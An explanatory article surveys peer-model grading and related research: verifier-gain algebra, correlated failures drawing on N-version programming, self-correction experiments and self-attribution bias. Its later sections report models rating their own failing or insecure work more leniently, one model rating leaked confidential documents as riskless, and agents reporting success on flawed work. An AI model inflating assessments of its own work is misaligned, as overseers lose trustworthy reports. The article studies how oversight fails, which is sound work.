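# Peer-model grading: can a second AI model catch the errors a model misses in its own work?

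## What peer-model grading is and what it is meant to fix

Peer-model grading means having one AI model judge the work of another model of roughly equal ability. The work may be a computer program, a proof, an answer to a question or a summary. The judgement can determine whether the work is released, whether a person reviews it first, or how the model that produced it is trained further. The practice is based on the everyday observation that people proofread their own writing badly, and on the hope that two models with different training have different weaknesses.

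Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, gave several AI reviewers a short function that computed the final reserve of fuel an aircraft must keep. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets this reserve at 30 minutes of flight for jets and 45 for piston-engined aircraft, but Zietsman had deliberately swapped the two figures. The swap looks sensible because a larger aircraft might seem to need more reserve. Claude, Anthropic's model, mistook the swapped figures for the real rule and passed the code, while Google's Gemini flagged them. Claude was reviewing code it had not written, but if it had written the function from the same mistaken version of the rule, it would have applied that version in its review too. Using a different model does not guarantee that the error will be caught, since OpenAI's Codex also passed the function.

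Errors from ordinary work tend to be more mundane. In April 2026, GitHub, the code-hosting company, added a feature called Rubber Duck to its command-line coding assistant. It uses a GPT model from OpenAI to review what a Claude model has planned or written. On one project, the GPT reviewer found a loop that wrote to the same dictionary key on every pass, so three of the four categories of search filter were missing from every query, without an error message.

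Claude was very unlikely to find the fuel error by looking harder, because it had the rule wrong. Noticing the loop takes attention but no special knowledge, so a second look by Claude might have caught it just as well as a first look by GPT. Much of the argument over peer grading depends on which kind of error is more common.

### Why the question has become practical

People used to do this checking, but they have less and less time for it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, says that the company's code per engineer grew 200% in a year. It describes review as a bottleneck and says that many proposed changes were only skimmed. *How Much Effort Does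 an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers, which showed that review time per proposed change rose by 91% in teams that use AI heavily.

Researchers have long worried about a harder version of the problem, which they call scalable oversight. It concerns how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume will probably overwhelm reviewers well before difficulty does. They quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, on having "no choice but to ask another astra to read/use the outputs of astra". Astra is OpenAI's GPT-6 model, so roon is describing the use of a second copy of the same model. Peer grading raises the question of whether a lab would do better to use another developer's model.

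### The parties, and what a grade looks like

The *policy* is the model whose output is being graded. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means the system in training, but it also applies to a model that has finished training. A *grader* is any model that judges an output; papers also call it a judge, verifier, reviewer or monitor. A *peer model* is a grader that was trained separately from the policy and has roughly comparable ability. *Ground truth* is the correct answer or true label that an experimenter uses to score both the policy and the grader. In the fuel case, it is the published rule. In ordinary use, a peer does not have the ground truth.

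A *model family* is one developer's line of models, which share much of their data, design and training. Claude models of different sizes are one family, and GPT models are another. A product's name may not show which family its model belongs to. For example, Amazon's Q assistant, one of Zietsman's reviewers, ran on a Claude model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that two companies can likewise be independent in their engineering, management and finances, meet the established standard for independent verification of software, and still share blind spots because both license the same model.

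Grades take several forms, the simplest being accept or reject. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), a model reads finished code without being told who wrote it, then accepts or rejects it. Shen and colleagues also ask the reviewer for the findings behind its verdict, and they instruct it to fail a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. Complaints about style go into the feedback but are not grounds for failing the change.

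A grade can also be a score. One way to get a score is to prompt the grader for a number. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) computes one without having the peer generate any text. It runs the question and the policy's answer through the peer and records the probability the peer assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer. The score is the peer's perplexity on the answer, which is the exponential of minus the average log probability. Perplexity is higher when the peer assigns the answer's tokens lower probabilities. Suppose the question is what year the United States entered the Second World War, the policy answers 1942, and the answer counts as a single token. If the peer gives that token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If it gives one in a hundred, the perplexity is 100, and the answer deserves a second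 look.

A written critique gives more information than a grade alone. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the reviewing model sorts its concerns into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions, and proposes a fix for each. It cannot change the code. The model that did the work reads the critique and decides what to do about it, so a correct objection may not lead to a fix. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that splits writing and reviewing between two vendors' models. As an added safeguard, the writing model must produce a test that reproduces a bug before fixing it, so the reviewer can run the test as well as read the code.

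The peer can also solve the problem itself, and a program then compares the two answers. Since the peer never sees the policy's reasoning, a persuasive but wrong argument cannot sway it. However, this method requires the peer to produce a full second solution. Dates and numbers are easy to compare, but code is harder because two correct versions may have almost no lines in common.

### What people do with the grade

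The simplest use is filtering. Outputs that the grader accepts go through, and the rest are retried or discarded. If the policy has made several attempts at one task, the grader can choose among them.

Grades can also help people decide which outputs to check. Gorbett and Jana propose their score as a lightweight way to triage answers, either marking them for a closer check or withholding them. Similarly, the agents in Anthropic's review tool post ranked findings on a proposed change, and a person still has to approve the change. A rough grader may be good enough for this, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. The danger is in the errors the grader misses, because people will stop reading outputs that aren't flagged.

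Peer grading is most demanding when the grades serve as rewards. In reinforcement learning, the policy makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score highly more likely. If a peer model assigns the scores, its judgments shape how the policy behaves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI oversight" to cover both models that score outputs and models that supply labels for training. A filter that wrongly passes one answer in fifty lets through only those bad answers, but a reward with the same flaw trains the policy to produce more answers like them.

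### Four other ways to check the same work

In *self-review* the policy judges its own output in the conversation that produced it, with all its earlier reasoning still in view, including any statement that the job is done. Coding agents do a version of this when they write their own tests. Cuadron and Gupta describe how this fails when the tests contain the same misunderstanding as the code. The tests pass, the agent reports success, and the next piece of work builds on the mistake.

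*Fresh-session review* uses the same model in a new conversation. Song (2026) explains in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that a fresh reviewer's findings depend only on the work, while a self-reviewer's also depend on the transcript of its making. The model's training and knowledge are the same in both cases. Asking one Astra to read another's output is an example. Anthropic's use of Claude agents to review code that Claude wrote mostly fits the definition too, although the reviewer may be a different Claude model.

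A stronger supervisor is a grader with clearly more ability than the policy. Work on using models as judges has often assumed that one is available, and many are if the policy is a small or old model. But few or no models are stronger than a leading lab's newest model, so its graders have to be peers or weaker models.

The remaining alternative is a mechanical check. A test suite runs the program and compares its output with the expected output. A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a formal proof. Neither relies on a model's factual beliefs, which could be wrong. Where such a check exists and covers the requirement, a peer's opinion adds little, and experimenters use these checks as ground truth. Cuadron and Gupta, for example, grade code with hidden tests that the original developers wrote. They first confirm that the tests fail before the developers' change and pass after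 it.

But a mechanical check can test only what somebody thought to specify. Shen and colleagues study code changes that pass a benchmark's tests but fail a stronger set, and they warn that the stronger tests sometimes require behaviour the original request never mentioned. Zietsman argues that changing the reviewer makes shared errors less likely but does not supply a statement of what the code is for. Without that statement, even a reviewer from another model family can only compare the code with its own idea of what the code should do. This worked for the fuel reserve because Gemini happened to know the rule, but it could not work for a rule that exists only in one company's internal policy unless someone shows the reviewer the policy.

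### What has to be true for a peer to help

GitHub makes the usual argument that a model reviewing its own work has the same training and therefore the same blind spots, while a model from another family is less likely to share them. This argument combines several claims that can be tested separately.

1. The policy misses errors that it has the knowledge to catch.
2. The peer's misses fall in different places from the policy's.
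3. The peer's grade stays informative once someone acts on it or trains against it.

The claim about missed errors is that a policy fails to catch mistakes it knows enough to recognize. Gorbett and Jana stress that a policy's own uncertainty gives no warning when the policy is confidently wrong, so something other than its confidence has to expose the mistake. Experiments on self-judgement test whether the policy had the knowledge by showing it its own error again, in a new conversation or as another author's work, and checking whether it now objects. If it does, self-review failed to use what the policy knew. People often cite this blindness as the reason to bring in a peer, but on its own it is a better reason to start a new session with the same model, since that would have caught the error too.

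The case for using a *different* model depends on the claim that its misses fall on different outputs from the policy's. A peer that grades nine outputs in ten correctly adds very little if the ones it misjudges are the ones the policy gets wrong. There is reason to expect some difference between model families, since developers choose their own data and training methods. But families may also share errors, because a convention that is rare in public text will be rare in every developer's training data, and models that learned from the same textbooks can have learned the same mistake.

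A peer model can grade a fixed set of outputs well and still provide a poor reward for training. Experimenters usually test a grader on a set of right and wrong outputs that nobody chose with that grader in mind, but using its grades changes the outputs. When the peer filters outputs, the errors that remain are the ones it missed. When a policy revises its work after a critique, it may drop a correct answer because the peer criticized it. Training changes the outputs most, since it moves the policy towards whatever the peer rewards, including faults the peer reliably misses.

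### Other explanations for a gain

If fewer errors go undetected after a team adds a peer model, that does not show that the difference between the models caused the improvement, because peer review usually changes several other things at the same time.

Switching to a peer model usually changes the context as well as the model. The peer normally isn't given the conversation that led the policy to its answer, but a new session with the policy would have the same advantage. In some of Song's conditions, the outside model also gets the original request while the fresh-session reviewer gets only the finished work, and the reviewers have different system instructions. Song says that none of the comparisons isolates the change of model.

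It is harder to rule out that the peer helps because it is better at the task, not because it brings a second perspective. Matching the two models by accuracy on the task helps, but a single accuracy figure can hide large differences between kinds of problem. Swapping the roles is a better test. Greater ability probably explains most of the benefit if only one model helps the other, but it can hardly explain all of it if each catches errors that the other cannot find in a fresh review of its own work. Rubber Duck could be tested this way, because GitHub (2026) extended it in May so that a Claude model also reviews GPT's work.

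Two reviews by the same model will usually find more errors than one, because models vary from run to run and may catch a bug on the second reading that they missed on the first. Two reviews also take more computation. Song cites earlier advice to compare correction methods that use similar amounts of computation, but matches the number of reviews instead. That is easier, but one model's review can take far more computation than another's. A fair test would therefore compare a policy's fresh-session review plus a peer's review with two fresh-session reviews by the policy, giving every reviewer the same material and using about the same total computation on each side.

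## The probabilities that decide whether a second grader helps

A grader can reject a correct output or accept a wrong one, and a single accuracy figure combines the two errors. Its *true acceptance rate* is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Researchers usually call these the true and false positive rates. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines *verifier gain* as the accuracy of the outputs a grader accepts minus the policy's accuracy before grading.

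Suppose a policy produces 1,000 outputs, 800 of them correct, and the grader accepts 720 of the correct ones. The grader's true acceptance rate is 90%. The usefulness of its grades then depends on how many of the 200 wrong outputs it accepts.

| Wrong outputs accepted | False acceptance rate | Accuracy of accepted outputs | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 | 20% | 94.7% | 14.7 points |
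| 120 of 200 | 60% | 85.7% | 5.7 points |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 80.0% | 0 |

A grader that accepts 180 of the wrong outputs accepts right and wrong ones at the same rate. It discards a tenth of each, so the proportion of right outputs doesn't change, and discarding a tenth at random would work as well. Accuracy doesn't show whether a grader does better than random rejection. The grader that accepts 120 wrong outputs gives the right verdict 800 times in 1,000, but so would a grader that accepted everything.

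Write *a* for the policy's accuracy, *t* for the true acceptance rate and *f* for the false acceptance rate. The accepted outputs contain *at* correct ones for every (1 − *a*)*f* wrong ones, and a little algebra gives

gain = *a*(1 − *a*)(*t* − *f*) / [*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*]

The gain is positive only if *t* is larger than *f*, and it can never exceed 1 − *a*, the policy's error rate. Before grading, the odds that an output is correct are 4 to 1, and acceptance multiplies them by *t*/*f*. With a true acceptance rate of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 20%, the odds become 18 to 1. Halving the false acceptance rate would double them to 36 to 1, whereas raising the true acceptance rate to 100% would increase them only to 20 to 1.

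Lu and colleagues also use the gain to predict what happens when a policy keeps trying until the grader accepts an answer. They tested the prediction on 144 pairings of twelve models, with up to ten attempts per problem, and it fitted better at ten attempts than at three. The prediction can still be wrong if problems differ a lot in difficulty. If the policy always solves 800 of the problems and never solves the other 200, each retry on the 200 produces another wrong answer until the grader accepts one, and final accuracy is still 80%. A team that withheld the rejected answers instead of retrying would get the full gain but leave some questions unanswered.

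### When two models fail together

The relevant false acceptance rate is how often the peer accepts the policy's own errors, and it depends on whether the peer is prone to the same errors. Researchers often start with how often two models fail on the same problems, which is easier to measure.

Let both models have accuracy *a*. Score each problem 1 if a model fails and 0 if it succeeds, so that each model's scores have mean 1 − *a* and variance *a*(1 − *a*). The chance that both fail is the average of the two scores multiplied together, which equals the product of the means plus the covariance. The error correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the variance, so

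P(both fail) = (1 − *a*)² + *r*·*a*(1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.4, both models fail on 10.4% of problems, compared with 4% if their failures were independent. The policy fails on 20% of problems, so the peer also fails on 52% of those.

These numbers apply directly when the peer solves each problem itself and a program compares the answers. Out of 1,000 problems, the policy gets 200 wrong, and the peer gets 96 of those right. Comparison catches those 96 errors, plus any where the two models give different wrong answers. If the models' errors were independent, it would catch at least 160. Comparison also flags 96 correct answers, on the problems where only the peer failed. Since the two models are equally accurate, a disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which.

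For a peer that reads and judges the policy's work, 52% is only a guide, because solving a problem and spotting an error in someone's solution are different tasks. Finding a factor of a large number can take a very long time, while checking a proposed factor takes one division, so a model that could not have solved the problem may still grade it perfectly. A fluent but flawed derivation may also persuade a model that would have answered correctly by itself. The guide is probably most reliable for errors that come from a false belief, such as the swapped fuel reserves in Zietsman's test, because a peer that believes the wrong rule will apply it both when solving and when grading.

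### N-version programming

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the first proposal for N-version programming to 1978. In this method, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. The idea came from hardware, where a spare component takes over from a worn one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that an identical copy of a program gives no such protection, because it contains the same design faults. Programs written by different teams might not share those faults. If their failures were independent, a vote among three programs that each fail once in a thousand inputs would fail about three times in a million.

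Airbus used the method in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it judged that keeping teams apart would restrict the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements. Some systems used only two programs and stopped whenever the two disagreed. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, for example, a disagreement turned the signals red.

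*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

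Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two inputs eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, by Shape of Code's calculation. Programs from one university shared faults with programs from the other. Several students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle they form, and more than one remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding and found no fault in the specification.

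They also offered a less obvious explanation for why about half of the faults they found involved more than one program. Testing may remove one-off slips and leave the misconceptions that many people share. If so, a peer model that reviews code that has already passed its tests has a harder set of errors to catch than it would in the policy's raw output.

Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize from the one small problem they had tested. They wrote that N-version programming might still work, but less well than the independence calculation predicted.

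### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown that this would happen even if the teams had nothing in common but the task. Take all the programs that a population of programmers might write, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*. This is a measure of how hard *x* is. Two programs drawn at random from the population both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over inputs, that comes to

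P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice independently written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

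Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs a voting system would need to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, if the programs had an average failure rate of two in ten thousand. For one distribution of difficulty that they thought reasonable, it would need seventeen. If the programs failed independently, it would need only five.

Difficulty alone can also produce the correlation in the earlier example. Suppose neither model ever fails on 615 of 1,000 problems, and each fails independently with probability 0.52 on the other 385. Each model is then 80% accurate, and both fail on 10.4% of problems, as before. So a high error correlation does not prove that two models learned the same mistakes from the same data. If the correlation comes from problems that are hard for every model, switching to another developer's model will not reduce it.

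In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) allowed the teams to use different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The covariance between the two functions replaces the variance in the formula. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than independence predicts. In these terms, the case for a peer from another model family is that its difficulty function differs from the policy's.

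In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI models from several developers. They asked 23 models to write the missile program in three languages each, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 opening tests. On the million-input run, 27 of those 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the triangle is obtuse. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several developers' models.

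Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. The improvement is less impressive than it looks because one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs. None of the admitted programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed, so pairing one with any other program would have exposed all of the other program's failures, but only because the Codex program was right. That advantage comes from capability and is little evidence that using a different model helps in itself.

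### From writing programs to finding faults

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) extended the same mathematics from doing a task to checking it, with faults in place of inputs. Let θ_A(*i*) be the chance that reviewing procedure A misses fault *i*. If the procedure runs twice, the chance that both runs miss a random fault is the average of θ_A², which is at least the square of the average θ_A, the value independence would predict. A fault that escaped the first run is probably difficult for that procedure, so the second run is likely to miss it too. With a second procedure B, the chance that both miss the fault is the average of θ_A·θ_B, which can be higher or lower than independence predicts.

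This is close to the choice between two fresh-session reviews by one model and one review each by two models. Littlewood and colleagues prove that if two runs of A would do exactly as well as two runs of B, one run of each does better, unless exactly the same faults are hard for both to find. But if B is much worse than A, a second run of A may be better than adding a run of B, even when B finds different faults.

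They illustrated the theory with data on students who had learned to check railway signalling software. One group read the code and the other ran tests, on two programs with eight planted errors each. In the second program, 81% of the readers missed one error that only 28% of the testers missed, and 15% of the readers missed another that 94% of the testers missed. From the miss rates on this program, the researchers calculated that two code readings would leave 25.3% of the errors undetected and two rounds of testing 32.9%. One of each would leave 17.9%, less than the 21.7% expected if the two methods missed errors independently. Testing was the weaker method by itself, so greater ability cannot explain why adding it helped more than a second reading. In the first program, the two methods' difficulties were slightly positively correlated, but the mixed pair would still leave fewer errors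 undetected than two readings (19.9% against 23.5%).

Sixteen errors is a very small sample, and reading code differs from running it more than one language model's reading of the code differs from another's. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If an output must pass two reviewers and each accepts 90% of correct outputs, as few as 80% of correct outputs may pass both.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, put the dependence into a single discount. In their stylised model of AI agents that divide up a task, a grader has a nominal catch rate *q*, the share of errors it would detect if its failings had nothing to do with the generator's. With probability ρ the two share the cause of the error, and then the grader misses it. The effective catch rate is

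*q*(1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0.4, the grader in the first row of the table, which catches 80% of errors, has an effective catch rate of only 48%. It then accepts 104 of the 200 wrong outputs instead of 40. The accepted outputs are 87.4% correct, and the verifier gain drops from 14.7 points to 7.4. The false acceptance rate of 52% matches the joint-failure formula's result because the two formulas give the same result when the catch rate equals the peer's accuracy and ρ equals *r*.

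Anchan and Sen assume this rule without measuring it. The discount is also easy to apply twice by mistake, because a catch rate measured on the policy's own errors already reflects any blind spots the two models share. The discount is meant for a catch rate from elsewhere, such as a benchmark of errors that people planted or other models made.

### What a second model can know

A more general objection to peer grading comes from information theory. The *mutual information* between two things measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, if Z is computed from Y alone, Z cannot have more mutual information with the truth than Y does. Models that only exchange outputs therefore cannot gain evidence about the truth that none of them already had. Anchan and Sen cite a version by Ao and colleagues, who prove that a network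 of agents with no new outside signals can do no better than one ideal decision-maker with all the same information.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) applies the inequality to debates in which copies of one model repeatedly rewrite each other's answers. Each round depends only on the round before, so on average the answers cannot become more informative about the original evidence. In one set-up, the answers kept 88% of their original accuracy, but a score for how well the evidence supported their claims fell by 43%. A procedure that sent the models back to the evidence recovered 98% of the original score.

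The inequality applies in full to a grader that sees only the policy's summary of a document and has no other information about the subject. It limits a peer less if the peer reads the document itself, runs a test or looks up a rule, because that evidence did not pass through the policy. The peer's training also gives it evidence, which is how Gemini could flag the swapped fuel reserves. The theorem limits the information the two models can have together, but that limit may be well above what the policy has alone. The peer's verdict adds only the information that the policy's output does not already contain, which may be none if both models have the same information.

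A second reply would apply even to a fresh session of the same model. The theorem describes an ideal reasoner that extracts everything its evidence implies, and real models don't do this. The number 8,051 fully determines its own prime factors, so someone who says "83 times 97" adds no information in the technical sense, but most people would find it useful. Similarly, a model may process the same evidence better in a new conversation than at the end of a long one.

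Anchan and Sen found some evidence that long contexts impair some of a model's abilities but not others. They gave a small open model the same arithmetic problems with up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front. Its arithmetic got no worse, with error rates between 3.5% and 6% at every length. But as the text got longer, the model more often failed to follow an instruction about how to present the answer. It left out the required line in none of its responses at the shortest length and in 25.5% at the longest. In a second experiment, on reconciling a ledger, a chain of fresh sessions that each handled five transactions did better than one continuous session at 20, 50 and 100 transactions.

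In both experiments the model was doing a task, not checking work, so neither shows that a model checks better in a fresh context. Anchan and Sen call that idea plausible but not established. They propose testing it by giving one model the same output and checking prompt twice, once in the conversation that produced the output and once in a new one.

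## Experiments on how models judge their own work

Several experiments come close to the test that Anchan and Sen propose. The experimenters keep a piece of work the same, change only who appears to have produced it, and see whether a model's judgement of it changes. This research grew out of the older question of whether a model can improve an answer by rereading it.

### Self-correction without outside help

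In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, criticize the answer and then answer again using the criticism. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on those problems, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in the multiple-choice questions often look somewhat relevant, and Huang and colleagues think that the request for a review pushed the model towards another option.

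Huang and colleagues traced the gains that earlier papers had reported from the same procedure to experimenters using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The model therefore revised only its wrong answers and could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the word problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with this help and fell to 74.7% without it. GPT-3.5 could often produce a better answer but could not tell which of its answers needed replacing.

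Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the two effects of revision. Let *R* be the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils. For a model with starting accuracy *a*,

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*R* − *aH*

Whether a model gains from revising its answers depends heavily on its starting accuracy. Among the 29 open-weight models that Zhang tested, Llama 3.1 8B on the word problems and Llama 3.1 70B on yes-or-no reading questions both repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model started at 17.4% accuracy and gained 25.5 points, even though it spoiled 19.1% of its right answers. The 70B model spoiled only 5.4% but lost 1.1 points, because it started at 89.3% and had few errors to repair. At 95% accuracy, a model that repairs 35% of its errors loses accuracy by revising if it spoils more than 1.8% of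 its right answers. The 8B model's starting score is very low for such easy problems, and some of its repairs may have been to the format and not the arithmetic, because Zhang counts an answer as wrong if the scoring program can't find it.

Newer models correct themselves better than the ones Huang tested, though not on every task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. The largest gains were on logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on these puzzles on average, and changed at most 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong. The corresponding figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of expert-level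 questions were 10.6% and 9.3%. Revision seems to work when a model can check its answer against something stated in the question.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, do much of their checking during the first attempt. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, took 3,427 mathematical solutions from each of eight such models and marked every point where the working reached a possible answer. The working after the first possible answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Over 90% of these rechecks confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) likewise reports that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering fixed just five failed answers, all by changing the format.

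Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on solutions with varying amounts of rechecking. The models that saw the most rechecking scored about four points higher than those that saw the least, and nearly all of the difference came from better first answers. So reasoning has probably made models more accurate without making them much better at overturning a finished answer. The model has already missed the remaining errors in one check, which may make them harder for it to find in another. Similarly, the bugs that remained after Knight and Leveson's initial tests were often ones that several programmers shared.

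### The self-correction blind spot

Huang's experiments don't show whether a model fails to fix an error because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. Suppose the error is answering 3 when asked what 1 + 1 equals. In one condition, Tsui inserts the wrong answer into the model's own response and lets the model continue from there. In the other, a user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies to it. Only the markers that show who is speaking differ between the two conditions.

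Tsui ran this experiment on 14 open models that don't do extended reasoning. The table gives the average share of cases in which the models reached the right answer. The last column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own response.

| Test set | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's response | Same, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
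| School word problems with a planted mistake | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics with errors from real model solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The *self-correction blind spot* is one minus the ratio of the two success rates:

blind spot = 1 − (success on errors in its own response) / (success on the same errors in a user's message)

Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 1.9% of the mistakes planted in its own responses to word problems, and from 65.2% of the same mistakes in a user's message. Its blind spot was therefore 97%, meaning that its recovery rate was 97% lower for mistakes in its own responses. The average blind spot across all 14 models and three test sets was 64.5%, and adding "Wait" reduced that average by 89.3%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and a few did slightly better on errors in their own responses.

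Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets Tsui examined, the median example contains no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of those examples were unrelated to mathematics, so the model probably learned to correct itself rather than gaining new mathematical knowledge.

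Tsui also measured the average difference between a model's internal activations in the two conditions, then subtracted it while the model was processing an error in its own response. This made the model represent the error more like something a user had written. Llama 3.1 8B's success on the word problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The model's representation of who is speaking therefore causes part of the blind spot, at least in the two small models Tsui examined this way.

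The 64.5% blind spot measures how seldom a model corrects itself unprompted, not the share of errors that self-review misses. When the error is in the model's own response, nobody asks the model to check it, and the model can simply stop. A user who sends a wrong answer more or less invites a correction. "Wait" therefore works partly as a prompt to check. Because every item in the benchmark contains an error, the results can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. That is the harm rate in Zhang's formula, and for an accurate model it matters more than the recovery rate.

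### What happens with a model's own errors

Most of the planted errors are ones that the tested model would not have made, so in a revised version of the paper Tsui added errors that three small models had made themselves, taken from existing collections of wrong solutions. But if a model had noticed and fixed its mistake while writing, the solution would have been right and would not be in the collection. The model's success rate on these errors in its own response is therefore zero because of how the errors were selected. The formula then gives a blind spot of 100% as soon as the model catches a single error in a user's message, even for a model that corrects itself very well.

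Tsui measured how many of these errors a model corrects when they appear in a user's message. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8%, depending on the model and the kind of question, in samples of 76 to 274 errors. The models could fix these errors but had left them in their own work. The uncorrected errors are ambiguous. The model may have lacked the knowledge to fix them, or it may have needed a direct request to check. It may also have detected an error without finding the right answer, which would count as a failure here, although a reviewer would only need to detect the error. Tsui therefore treats the figures as a lower bound.

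The gap between 64.5% and these much lower figures matters for peer grading. Models miss planted errors mostly because they fail to use what they know, and a change of conversation would fix that. A change of conversation alone recovers at least a few per cent of the errors that small models really make, and nobody knows how much more a careful review by the same model would recover.

### Rating work inside and outside the conversation

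In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate work on a numerical scale under three arrangements. In the *same-turn* arrangement, the model produces the work and rates it in one response. In the *previous-turn* arrangement, the work appears in an earlier response by the model, and the user then asks for a rating. In the baseline, a fresh-session review, the user supplies the work in a new conversation. The work included fixes for bugs in real software projects, code with security flaws, and actions a model had taken with email and other tools.

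A bug fix counted as correct if it passed the project's own tests. Khullar and colleagues report how well the ratings separate passing from failing fixes as an *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen passing fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Where the model rates its own fix | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
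| Later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
| Same response | 0.89 |

The AUROC fell because the model's ratings of its own failing fixes rose more than its ratings of passing ones. Raising every rating by the same amount would not have changed the AUROC. A stricter pass mark can't fully correct for the uneven increase, because the ratings of failing fixes now overlap with those of passing ones.

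The other settings had no ground truth, but the shifts mostly went the same way. In one, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code inside the conversation as outside it. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 in the conversation where it had disclosed them. Reversals toward harsher judgments were five to ten times rarer.

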